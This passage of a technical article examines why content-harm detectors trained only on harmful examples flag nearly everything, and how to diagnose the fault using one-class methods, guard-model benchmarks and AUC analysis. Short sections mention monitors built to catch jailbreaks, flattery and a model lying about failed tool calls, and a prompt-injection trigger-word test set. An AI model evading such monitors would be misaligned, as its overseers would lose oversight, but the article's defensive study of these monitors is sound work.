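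The origin stands in for the missing negatives. This may sound arbitrary, but it makes more sense with a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two items as

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

Identical items have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity near 0. The detector then computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) − ρ

and flags a message if the result is at least zero. None of the weights αᵢ is negative. The linear detector derived earlier also added up similarities to the training threats, but it gave every message a positive offset, whereas the one-class SVM subtracts ρ. A message that resembles no threat has a sum near zero and falls below the boundary.

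The constant γ determines how quickly similarity to a training threat falls with distance. Suppose the embedding of a new message has a dot product of 0.70 with that of a training threat, and the embedding of a recipe has a dot product of 0.40. With γ = 0.01, their similarities to the threat are 0.994 and 0.988, so the boundary can hardly separate them. With γ = 10, the similarities are about 0.002 and 0.000006, so even a fairly typical new threat looks unlike the old one. Changing γ thus moves the detector between the extremes of flagging everything and recognising only its own training examples.

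Choosing a good γ without negatives is hard because held-out threats can show that the region is too small but not that it is too large. Choosing ν is also hard, since it limits the share of threats that the detector misses but doesn't directly control the false-positive rate. A one-class SVM with ν = 0.05 should have a recall of roughly 95% on similar threats, but its false-positive rate could be 1% or 90%, depending on how much harmless content falls inside the region.

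### Gradient descent finds the same direction

An ordinary positives-only detector is more like a one-class SVM than its behaviour suggests. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied linear detectors without a bias term, z(x) = w·x. They assumed some w gives every positive example a logit above zero and every negative example a logit below zero. With positives only, this means all the examples lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, which is likely for text embeddings that share a common direction.

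They proved that when gradient descent minimises the cross-entropy loss, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

where ŵ is the shortest w for which w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every positive example. The remainder grows much more slowly than log t, so the direction of w approaches that of ŵ. To simplify their notation, Soudry and colleagues flip the sign of each negative example and treat all labels as positive. A positives-only dataset has nothing to flip, so the theorem applies to it directly.

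The hard-margin version of a one-class SVM without a kernel requires every example to lie inside the boundary, so all the ξᵢ are zero. It minimises ½‖w‖² − ρ subject to w·xᵢ ≥ ρ. For any fixed ρ above zero, the shortest permitted w is ρŵ. The objective is then ½ρ²‖ŵ‖² − ρ, which is smallest at ρ = 1/‖ŵ‖². The solution is therefore ŵ/‖ŵ‖², which points in the same direction as ŵ.

So the two detectors eventually rank messages in the same order, and the main difference between them is where the threshold sits. The positives-only detector flags anything with a logit above 0 at the default threshold. The one-class SVM flags only messages that lie at least as far along ŵ as the least typical training threat. Suppose that threat has a similarity of 0.45 to the direction of ŵ, and that the four messages discussed earlier have these similarities:

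| Message | Similarity | Positives-only detector | Hard-margin one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about murdering a friend at chess | 0.75 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Threat in typical wording | 0.70 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Veiled threat | 0.50 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Soup recipe | 0.40 | Flagged | Not flagged |

The one-class SVM lets the recipe through but still flags the chess joke. No threshold could flag either threat without also flagging the joke, because the joke ranks above both.

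Adding a bias term, b, changes the result. Soudry and colleagues show that gradient descent then approaches the solution with the smallest ‖w‖² + b², subject to w·xᵢ + b ≥ 1. A standard SVM minimises only ‖w‖², so with positives alone it can set w to zero and b to 1, which gives every message the same score. Gradient descent keeps some of the ranking because its solution uses both w and b to meet the constraint.

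Convergence is also very slow. For almost all datasets, the gap between the current and final directions after t training steps shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The loss falls much faster, roughly as 1/t. Soudry and colleagues add that other optimisers, such as Adam, can lead to a different direction. A real detector may therefore end up some distance from the one-class solution. The theorem also covers deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer of weights.

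### Deep SVDD and its collapse

A one-class SVM works with fixed features, so its success depends on whether those features place threats close together and harmless messages elsewhere. Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) instead trains a neural network to produce suitable features. The network φ maps each training example to a point, and training tries to fit the points into a small sphere. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, give its simpler objective as

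(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

where c is the sphere's centre and the Wˡ are the weights of the network's layers. The centre is normally the average output of the network before training, and it stays fixed. Another version also learns the radius R and allows a fraction ν of the examples to fall outside. In a harm detector, a message inside the sphere would count as harmful.

The easiest way to make the sphere small is to map every input to its centre, c. A network can do this by setting its weights to zero and its final bias to c. Both terms of the objective are then zero, their lowest possible value, so weight decay favours this collapse. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the distance to the centre becomes constant and the radius shrinks to zero. Deep SVDD is normally used to find anomalies among normal items, and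 after a collapse it finds none. In a harm detector, the training class is the harmful one, so after the same collapse every message falls inside the sphere and is flagged.

The standard precautions are to remove all bias terms, to avoid activation functions with an upper or lower limit, and to choose a centre that the network can't reach by setting all its weights to zero. Chong and colleagues point out that these restrictions may force the network to learn worse features. They tested two alternatives:

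- A temporary extra layer has to predict several random yes-or-no labels for each item, and the labels change at every training step. The task is impossible, so its loss settles at log 2, or about 0.69, but the attempt keeps the features spread out.
- A penalty applies whenever the features within a batch of examples vary too little. The required variation starts high and falls by a factor of ten at regular intervals.

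These versions generally did better than standard Deep SVDD on image data, but neither contains any information about harmless items. A network could satisfy both by spreading threats out by length and still place a recipe among them.

Yang and colleagues instead prevent the failure by adding a few labelled anomalies. Their method keeps the training class inside one sphere and the anomalies outside a larger one, and puts the decision boundary between the two. Even if the inner sphere shrinks to a point, the boundary's radius stays above zero. For a harm detector, the anomalies would be harmless messages, so the detector would no longer be trained only on positive examples.

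### One-class hate-speech detection

*Deep One-Class Hate Speech Detection Model* (Bose and Su, 2022) provides the most direct evidence for one-class harm detection. Bose and Su argue that posts without hate speech have too little in common to form a class, so a detector should learn only what hate speech looks like. Their system turns each post into features using BERT, a pretrained language model, followed by a smaller network called a BiLSTM. A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel then classifies the post as hateful or not.

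They used four English datasets: the Davidson and SemEval-2019 collections of tweets, posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, and the HASOC-2019 collection from Facebook and Twitter. A fifth dataset combined all four. For each one they trained the SVM on hate speech alone and on a mixture of 95% hate speech and 5% other posts, trying outlier fractions from 1% to 5%. They also trained ordinary two-class versions of the network. These are the best F1 scores for the one-class versions, alongside the two-class BiLSTM:

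| Dataset | One-class, 100% hate | One-class, 95% hate and 5% non-hate | Two-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Stormfront | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| SemEval-2019 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| HASOC-2019 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Combined | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Bose and Su's conclusion that one-class classification beats two-class classification is based on one-class models whose training data included 5% non-hate posts. When trained on hate speech alone, the one-class model scored between 0.05 and 0.16 lower than the two-class model on every dataset.

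The hate-only scores look weaker still next to a detector that flags everything, whose F1 at a base rate of π is

2π / (1 + π)

Bose and Su say they calculated F1 on balanced data (π = 0.5), where flagging everything scores 0.667. Their hate-only models beat this score by 0.02 to 0.08 on four datasets but fell well short of it on HASOC-2019. None of the models they trained on HASOC-2019 alone, whether with one class or two, reached 0.667.

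The hate-only results would look better if the test data kept their original proportions. Hate speech makes up between 5% and 42% of each of the four original datasets, so flagging everything would score between 0.10 and 0.59.

Very different detectors can have an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data. One might have a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 76%, which is close to flagging everything. Another might have a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30%. Even the second would be of little use on a stream where 1% of posts are hateful, because only about one flag in 43 would be correct.

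The "100% hate" condition also used negative examples. Bose and Su trained the feature extractor with a two-class loss on both hateful and other posts, and only the SVM that followed it was trained on hate speech alone. The features may therefore already have separated the two groups. A system trained without negatives at every stage would probably have done worse.

It's unclear why 5% of non-hate posts helped so much. A one-class SVM takes no labels, so it treats these posts as more members of the class, which should enlarge the region it accepts. The SVM may have used its allowance for outliers to exclude some of them, but Bose and Su don't test this. The result is encouraging for a team that can find a few negatives, though it needs replication.

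Their other comparisons are mixed. Across four network types and five datasets, the one-class version scored higher than its two-class counterpart in nine cases, lower in eight and the same in three. It usually scored higher with BERT alone or BERT combined with the BiLSTM, but never with a convolutional network. Vaičiukynas and colleagues found that two-class models did clearly better in all three languages they tested.

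An earlier study, *Using KNN and SVM Based One-Class Classifier for Detecting Online Radicalization*, reported F-scores of 0.60 and 0.83 for two one-class methods on tweets promoting hate and extremism. The researchers hand-picked features they expected to distinguish extremist tweets from others, including religious terms, war-related terms, offensive words and negative emotions, so their choice drew on some knowledge of ordinary tweets. Hand-picking features may be the most realistic way to make one-class training work, but it relies on people knowing what the negatives look like.

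### Learning what is harmless instead

A developer can also train only on harmless content and flag whatever looks unusual. This is a form of out-of-distribution detection (detecting inputs that differ from the training data). It appeals to developers because harmful content keeps changing, and they can't collect examples of attacks that don't exist yet.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes T3, a detector trained only on about 40,000 safe prompts. Three embedding models convert each new prompt into numbers, and T3 measures how well the prompt fits among its nearest neighbours in the safe collection. A one-class SVM or a similar statistical model then turns these measurements into a score. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful tweets in the Davidson dataset, the SVM version wrongly flagged 3.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 10.7% for Perspective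 API, an established toxicity classifier.

However, the harmless test items came from the same sources as T3's training data, which were collections of instructions to chatbots, while the harmful items were tweets. A detector could do well on this test by distinguishing tweets from instructions. T3 did much worse on some harmful prompts that resemble ordinary requests. On XSTest, a set of short questions for studying excessive refusals, the SVM version had an AUC of 0.58 and the other version had 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. On BeaverTails, another safety dataset, the AUCs were 0.61 and 0.73.

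Ganguly and colleagues also tested a deliberately difficult dataset whose "safe" and "harmful" items were preferred and rejected chatbot responses. The two groups were nearly identical in embedding space, the safe responses contained plenty of profanity, and every method performed at about chance level. But T3 had an AUC of 0.98 against a method that disguises harmful requests as study questions, so it can detect some harmful requests that look harmless. They recommend using T3 to screen for outliers and a reasoning-based method for borderline cases.

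Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of this kind in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MOOD, contains a training set of safe and unsafe chatbot conversations and seven test sets covering kinds of failure absent from the training set, such as jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed function calls. They trained an ordinary two-class guard model and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. It caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of only 38.8% of the new kinds.

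They then added two measures of unusualness. Perplexity measures how surprising a conversation's words are to a language model trained on safe conversations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the guard model's internal activations are from those that safe conversations normally produce, taking into account how much each feature usually varies. The combined score is

guard score + λ × unusualness

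with λ as large as possible without reducing recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Average recall on the new failures rose to 45.7%. For jailbreaks it rose from 46.3% to 70.0%, but for insecure code it only went from 0% to 0.6%. The gain was still considerable compared with what a larger model could offer. In a separate comparison, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters plus outlier detection matched or beat one about 20 times its size without it.

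This approach can flag harmless content because it is unusual. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which the training data didn't include. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. The false-positive rate on familiar conversations was still 1%, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem.

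Outlier detectors also over-flag, but for a different reason. They flag harmless messages that are unlike the ones they have seen. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data cut the false-positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall on the new failures. This fix is easy once someone notices that Swahili speakers are being flagged, but 7.6% is still far above the intended 1%.

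## What does the fault look like in individual decisions?

An outlier detector flags harmless messages that look unfamiliar, such as the Swahili conversations. A positives-only detector also flags harmless messages that look familiar, so nearly every verdict is "harmful" and nearly every score is close to 1. The table compares invented scores from a positives-only detector with invented scores from a detector that only overreacts to violent words.

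| Message | Positives-only threat detector | Detector that overreacts to violent words |
|---|---|---|
| I'll find you and break your legs | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| This traffic is killing me | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Running ten minutes late, sorry | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| (no text) | 0.97 | 0.02 |

An operator can use the apology for being late to identify which fault is present, because nothing in it resembles a threat. The complaint about traffic doesn't help with this, since both detectors wrongly flag it. The scores in the middle column are also nearly useless for sorting a review queue, because the real threat and the traffic complaint both score 0.99.

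### A model with most of the symptoms

The closest published measurements come from models that weren't trained only on positive examples, so they show over-flagging but not whether such training causes it. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half harmful and half harmless. For each item, a model had to choose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag).

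Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. Its overall accuracy was 54%, barely above the roughly 50% it would have got by flagging everything. On a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, it flagged every item. One of its false positives was a remark that coming out to one's parents was hard but freeing, which mentions an identity but contains nothing harmful.

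Hu also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and how often those verdicts are right. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. Together with the error rates, these figures imply an average confidence of roughly 0.9 on both, so the model was about as confident when it wrongly flagged harmless items as when it correctly flagged harmful ones.

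This makes human review less effective. If reviewers took the least confident half of the verdicts, the error rate on the other half would fall only from 46% to 33%. Hu reduced the overconfidence by dividing every logit by about 9, which cut the overall calibration error from 0.37 to 0.12 but changed no verdicts. For example, a logit of 4.5 becomes 0.5, so the score falls from 0.99 to 0.62, but the item stays flagged.

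The format of the question caused part of the problem. When Hu swapped the letters so that B meant "flag", the false-positive rate fell from 97% to 33% on the XSTest questions and from 100% to 42% on the moral judgements. Rewording the instructions without swapping the letters lowered the two rates to 49% and 93%. A model can therefore flag almost everything partly because it favours a certain answer, whatever its training data contained.

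### Reasons for harmless text

Some detectors output a reason with each verdict. If a developer trains one only on harmful examples and their explanations, the training data has no explanations of why a message is fine. For the apology above, the detector might well write that the sender is warning someone of their arrival, which could be intimidating.

Guards with more varied training sometimes do this too. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) collects cases in which a guard described the image accurately but still attributed harm to a harmless pair of image and caption. In one case, the image showed a public figure in exaggerated clown make-up, and the guard's rationale was that the image and its caption could mock and distress the person.

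Such reasons can be convincing because they fit the verdict. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label a prompt safe or unsafe and then write a one-sentence reason. A separate classifier saw only the reason, with any words that gave away the label masked, and recovered the model's verdict about 97.5% of the time. This test counted a coherent reason for a wrong verdict as a success. The model wrote the reason after the verdict, so the reason couldn't have influenced the verdict.

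Models can also quote the same policy to support opposite decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked models to support their decisions about posts on the social network Bluesky with exact quotes from its rules. One post read "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and quoted the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 labelled it safe and quoted the rule that protects vigorous debate.

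Repetition is a more useful warning sign. In one experiment, Alderete and colleagues trained models on reasons that belonged to other prompts. The models wrote only one distinct reason for every 23 or every 100 prompts, depending on how the reasons were shuffled. If a detector's log shows the same sentence for dozens of unrelated messages, that sentence probably has little to do with any of them.

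### Errors that follow words and formats

In most published tests that show over-flagging, the detectors flag only some of the harmless inputs. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on NotInject, a set of prompts containing trigger words typical of prompt injection (attempts to slip unauthorised instructions into a chatbot's input). All the prompts are harmless, so every flag is a false positive. The table gives the false-positive rate by number of trigger words, with the number of flagged prompts out of 113 in brackets.

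| Guard model | 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% (2) | 5.3% (6) | 10.6% (12) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% (1) | 3.5% (4) |
| WildGuard | 0.9% (1) | 0.9% (1) | 2.7% (3) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% (3) |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% (2) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% (1) |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

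A positives-only detector would flag nearly 100% of prompts in every column, and nearly 100% of prompts with no trigger words. These guards were trained on both safe and unsafe examples, and they make more errors as the number of trigger words rises, although only Granite Guardian's increase involves more than a handful of prompts. Its average confidence in its false positives was also fairly low, between 61% and 71%.

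A detector that does well on NotInject can still over-flag harmless prompts elsewhere. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues developed, still flagged 12% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, a set that includes questions such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them, and the smallest version of Granite Guardian flagged 72%. ShieldGemma flagged few harmless prompts on either set, but two of its three versions had by far the lowest average F1 in the main comparison, so they may flag too few prompts overall.

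Lek and colleagues also fed prompts to the guards a few words at a time. In one example, several guards' scores jumped from low to nearly certain when the phrase "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase could reverse the classification. A positives-only detector would start with a high score, before it received any suspicious phrase.

A detector trained on plenty of negatives can still flag many harmless prompts, though not all. About 41% of the prompts that Alderete and colleagues used for training were safe. On familiar test prompts, their classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 78% to 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts let through, so a model that flagged everything would score 50%. But on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, the same classifiers flagged 27% to 66% of the prompts.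 A much larger general-purpose model, given instructions but no special training for the task, flagged 2% to 3%.

Both wording and format affect the classifiers' decisions. Putting the familiar test prompts in capital letters lowered balanced accuracy by 8 to 23 percentage points, though this figure doesn't show whether the classifiers made more false positives, more misses, or both.

A detector's false positives can also follow a pattern even when there are fairly few of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined a toxicity classifier that produced 118 false positives and 120 false negatives on 4,000 online comments. Its false-positive rate was about 3.2%, and the false positives were typically political or emotional comments.

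Some apparent over-flagging comes from applying the wrong rule. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models a policy that defined content as unsafe only if it contained usable instructions for something harmful. Some models also blocked requests that merely mentioned harmful procedures. Flagging those requests might be correct under another policy, so a reviewer needs to know which policy applies before counting errors.

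### When most of the examples are violations

Majumdar and colleagues describe a case that looks closer to positives-only training. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 Bluesky posts, including 1,000 sampled at random. Human annotators judged about 2.4% of the random posts harmful (the figure is 2.7% elsewhere in the paper). In one experiment, the researchers gave models short definitions of the harm categories and example posts from earlier moderation decisions. The examples were either the most typical posts in each category or those most similar to the post under review.

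These are the shares of random posts that four models flagged:

| Model | With typical examples | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 28.1% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 | 23.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 20.9% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.8% | 33.2% |

Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% in every version of the experiment, so examples don't always have this effect.

The full set of examples contained ten posts for each of nine harm categories and ten safe posts. To save memory, open-weight models such as the four in the table received the categories in three separate prompts, each with 20 to 40 violations and ten safe posts. The experiment therefore shows heavy over-flagging when the examples are mostly, but not only, violations. The examples also didn't change the models' parameters.

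The higher rates with similar examples fit the idea that harmful examples raise the scores of posts that resemble them. The prompt for a harmless joke would contain the ten most similar posts from each harm category and the ten most similar safe posts. The safe posts came from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies, so they may have looked less like the joke than the harmful posts did. Across ten models, the number of harmless posts wrongly labelled "rude" rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones.

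Some of the supposed violations used as examples may also have been harmless. They came from Bluesky's moderation system, and Majumdar and colleagues' annotators disagreed with that system's decisions on about one in six posts in a separate sample of flagged content.

### How errors add up across a case

A case may be a whole conversation, and many systems flag it if they flag any message in it. Suppose that each harmless message has a false-positive rate of f and that errors are independent. The probability of flagging a harmless conversation with n messages is then

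1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False-positive rate per message | 5 messages | 20 messages | 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

If the system flags 5% of harmless messages, it flags 64% of harmless 20-message conversations. To flag only 5% of those conversations, it would need to flag about 0.26% of harmless messages.

A team that sees most of its conversations flagged can't conclude from this alone that its detector flags everything. It should check how many messages are flagged in each conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, 64% of harmless 20-message conversations will contain at least one flagged message, and those conversations will contain 1.6 on average. A positives-only detector would flag all or nearly all 20 messages. Requiring two flagged messages instead of one would reduce the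 share of flagged conversations to 26% for the first detector, but would make no difference for the second.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that one in ten harmless conversations is about horror films, and that the detector flags half the messages in those conversations but none elsewhere. It still flags 5% of messages on average, but because the errors cluster, the system flags only about 10% of 20-message conversations.

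Errors can also spread within a conversation if the detector reads earlier messages as context. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe chatbot replies with either a safe or an unsafe prompt and asked detectors to judge only the reply. When the prompt was unsafe, the share of replies flagged was 42 percentage points higher for Qwen3Guard, 31 points higher for WildGuard and 6 points higher for LLaDA-Guard.

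The same formula applies to category modules that run in parallel. If ten modules each have a 5% false-positive rate and make independent errors, at least one of them will flag 40% of harmless messages. A conversation of 20 harmless messages involves 200 decisions, so at least one false flag is practically certain.

Shieldstral, a guard model in Majumdar and colleagues' tests, made ten separate calls for each post, one per harm category, and flagged the post if any score reached 0.5. It flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of those flags were correct. Independent errors of about 4% per call would be enough to produce that flag rate. A general-purpose Mistral model that made a single decision per post flagged 9.7%, although the two models also differ in other ways.

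Repeated decisions may also explain part of the over-flagging with example posts. In that experiment, Llama 4 judged each post under three separate prompts, and a flag from any one of them counted. With the full written policy in a single prompt and no examples, it flagged 6.7% of random posts.

A single module trained only on positive examples can make the whole system flag everything, even if the other nine modules never make a mistake. The same category would appear in the log every time, but an operator might miss this if the interface shows only "harmful".

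### A diagnostic procedure

When the training data are available, counting the negative examples is a good first step, since it takes a minute and can identify the cause directly. The following tests are for detectors whose training data are unavailable, or that over-flag despite having been trained on negatives.

Run the detector on a few hundred randomly chosen items from its ordinary traffic, and record the share it flags. This doesn't require labels if the base rate is roughly known, because the false-positive rate must be at least

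(flag rate − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

With similar examples, Gemma 3 flagged 55.1% of posts when only 2.4% were harmful, so it flagged at least 54% of the harmless posts. A flag rate near 100% proves severe over-flagging, but the cause could also be a very low threshold or a preference for one answer. A flag rate of 3% when 1% of posts are harmful is harder to interpret, because a good detector and one that misses every threat could both produce it. The test should therefore also include some known positives.

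The sample must be ordinary. Shieldstral flagged 7% of posts from verified organisations, compared with 34% of random posts, so testing it only on the organisations' posts would have made it look much better. The developer should also repeat the test after retraining. When Alderete and colleagues trained the same classifier several times with different random seeds, its false-positive rate on OR-Bench typically varied by 9 to 20 percentage points around the average.

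The next test is to score unrelated text, such as recipes, weather reports and random letters, and then an empty message. High scores on all of them suggest that the detector's offset, or the fixed wording of its prompt, is enough to trigger a flag. If the detector is a language model that chooses between lettered answers, swapping the letters shows how much of the high scores comes from the answer format. The empty message is weak evidence by itself and less informative than the recipes, because even a well-trained detector may never have seen one and could give it an arbitrary score. A low score on it doesn't rule out the fault either, since the network may treat blank input differently from real messages.

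If the system has several category modules, a tester can run each one on positive examples from the other categories. A threat module that flags ordinary scams but not recipes has probably learned something general about harmful or suspicious text. If it flags both, it may not have learned to separate anything. Some overlap is legitimate because a scam can include a threat, such as one to publish someone's photos, so a person should check the examples first. Passing this test doesn't prove that a module can recognise harmless content, since its only negative training examples may have been other kinds of harm.

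A final check is to plot scores separately for perhaps a hundred confirmed harmless items and a hundred positives. Logits are better to plot if they are available, because logits of 7 and 10 both appear as 1.00 when scores have two decimal places, and in standard 32-bit arithmetic every logit above about 17 gives a score of exactly 1.

If harmful and harmless items all score above the threshold but their scores remain apart, the detector flags everything but still ranks most harmful items above harmless ones. If only a few harmless items score high, reading them may reveal a shared word or format. If the two groups' scores overlap almost completely, no threshold can separate them, though the detector might still separate other kinds of content.

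## What does the AUC reveal about the fault, and what does it hide?

Plotting a detector's scores for harmful and harmless items shows whether it still separates them. The AUC summarizes that plot in one number. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless item in which the harmful item scores higher, with each tie counted as half.

Suppose a detector trained only on positive examples gives five threats the logits 6.0, 5.2, 4.8, 4.1 and 3.5, and five harmless messages the logits 4.4, 3.9, 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2.

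| Logit of the threat | Harmless messages that score lower |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | 5 |
| 5.2 | 5 |
| 4.8 | 5 |
| 4.1 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3 |

The detector orders 22 of the 25 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.88. But even the lowest logit, 2.2, gives a score of 0.90, so the detector flags all ten messages at the default threshold of 0.5.

A detector can flag everything and still have a high AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Lowering every logit by 4 would leave the AUC at 0.88, but the detector would then flag only one harmless message.

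### The ROC curve

AUC is short for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

With a threshold above 6.0, the detector flags nothing, so the curve starts at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, each threat it passes moves the curve up by a fifth, and each harmless message moves it right by a fifth. In the example, the curve climbs three steps, moves right, up, right and up by one step each, and then runs along the top to the top right corner.

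The area consists of five strips, one for each harmless message. Each strip is 0.2 wide, and its height is the share of threats that outrank the message. The heights are 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is again 0.88.

At the default threshold, the detector's recall and false-positive rate are both 100%, which puts it in the top right corner of the ROC plot. A detector that gives every message the same score is at that point too, but its ROC curve is a straight diagonal with an area of 0.5. So the AUC shows whether a detector still ranks harmful messages above harmless ones, while recall and the false-positive rate at the default threshold do not.

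F1 can't reveal the fault either. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) describes a task in which most sentences belong to the positive class. A classifier that labels every sentence positive would get an F1 of about 0.93 on this task, but an AUC of 0.5.

An AUC from ten items is also very noisy. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives the variance of the AUC for a detector whose scores have nothing to do with the labels:

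variance = (P + N + 1) / (12PN)

where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, the standard deviation is 0.19, and random scores would produce an AUC of 0.88 or more about 3% of the time. With 100 of each, it falls to 0.04.

### Ties and rounding

The AUC of the same ten messages also depends on how the detector reports its scores.

| Output | Tied pairs out of 25 | AUC |
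|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0 | 0.88 |
| Scores with two decimals | 3 | 0.82 |
| Scores with one decimal | 15 | 0.70 |
| Verdicts only | 25 | 0.50 |

The detector is the same in every row. Training on positives alone keeps pushing its scores towards 1, so they all lie between 0.90 and 1, and rounding merges many of them. At one decimal place, all five threats and three of the harmless messages score 1.0. The same rounding would do much less damage to a detector whose scores spread over the whole range.

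A low AUC can therefore mean either that the detector has lost its ranking or that its scores are tied. Counting the ties helps distinguish these cases. If t is the share of tied pairs, the AUC from unrounded scores must lie within t/2 of the rounded one. With scores rounded to two decimals, t is 0.12, so the true AUC is between 0.76 and 0.88. With one decimal, it could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1. With verdicts alone, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a developer who concludes from an AUC of 0.50 that the model has learned nothing may be discarding a good ranking.

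For verdicts, the AUC has a simple formula:

AUC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

An AUC is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was computed from a detector's verdicts or its logits. The chat-message module described at the beginning, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%, would have an AUC of 0.88 computed from its verdicts. The ten-message detector has the same AUC computed from its logits, even though it flags everything.

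Ties can also leave a detector without a usable threshold. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) scored prompts by generating 100 chatbot replies to each and counting the refusals. On 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts, this method was 80.5% accurate at its best threshold. It caught half the toxic prompts at a false-positive rate of 10%, but none at 1%. They think this was probably because the chatbot refused some harmless prompts all 100 times, so even the highest possible threshold flagged them. A finer-grained score, the logit for starting the reply with "I", was slightly less accurate but caught 31% of the toxic prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

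### A test set with no negatives

If a test set contains only threats, there are no pairs to count, so the AUC is zero divided by zero. Software usually stops with an error or returns "not a number", which is harder to overlook than a recall of 100%.

The problem also occurs in published benchmarks. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) evaluates detectors on nine sets of malicious prompts, only four of which also include harmless ones. To get an AUC for all nine, the study compares each set with one shared pool of harmless prompts.

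A shared pool is a sensible fix, but a detector could then get a high AUC by telling the two collections apart, as T3 might have done with tweets and instructions. A developer who adds harmless messages to a folder of threats takes the same risk.

### When decisions change but the ranking doesn't

The class mix in training can greatly change a detector's decisions while barely changing its AUC. The clearest measurements come from radiology, where Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RadSight*, trained a model to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a scan shows a given disease. For CT-RATE, a collection of chest scans, the questions covered 18 diseases per patient, and the correct answer was "no" 4.2 times as often as "yes". They compared training on this natural mix with training on equal numbers of both answers.

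| | Natural mix | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 30.4% | 71.9% |
| False-positive rate | 3.6% | about 28% |
| Accuracy | 83.8% | 71.7% |
| AUC | 79.7% | 79.0% |

The 28% follows from the published accuracy and the ratio of the two classes. With the natural mix, the model never gave a positive answer for four of the diseases. Across diseases, balancing the classes changed recall by a median of 51.2 percentage points and the AUC by 0.5 percentage points.

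This fits the earlier derivation, in which the class mix mainly sets the offset added to every item's logit. For a detector with only a bias, changing the mix from 1:4.2 to 1:1 raises the logit by log 4.2, or about 1.4. An equal rise for every item would leave the AUC unchanged.

Extrapolating from this to positives-only training is risky, so each positives-only detector needs its own test. Both mixes contained plenty of negatives, and Liu and colleagues caution that rebalancing can still alter the ranking a model learns. With no negatives, the same formula gives an infinite offset. The image networks described earlier that learned from one class with the plain loss had AUCs of only 53% to 57%. The model trained on the natural mix also had the opposite fault, missing most positives and flagging few negatives.

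If the detector started as a pretrained language model, it helps to compare its AUC with that model's AUC on the same items before the extra training. A similar AUC suggests that training mostly raised the scores together. A large drop that ties don't explain suggests that training damaged the ranking.

### The choice of negatives

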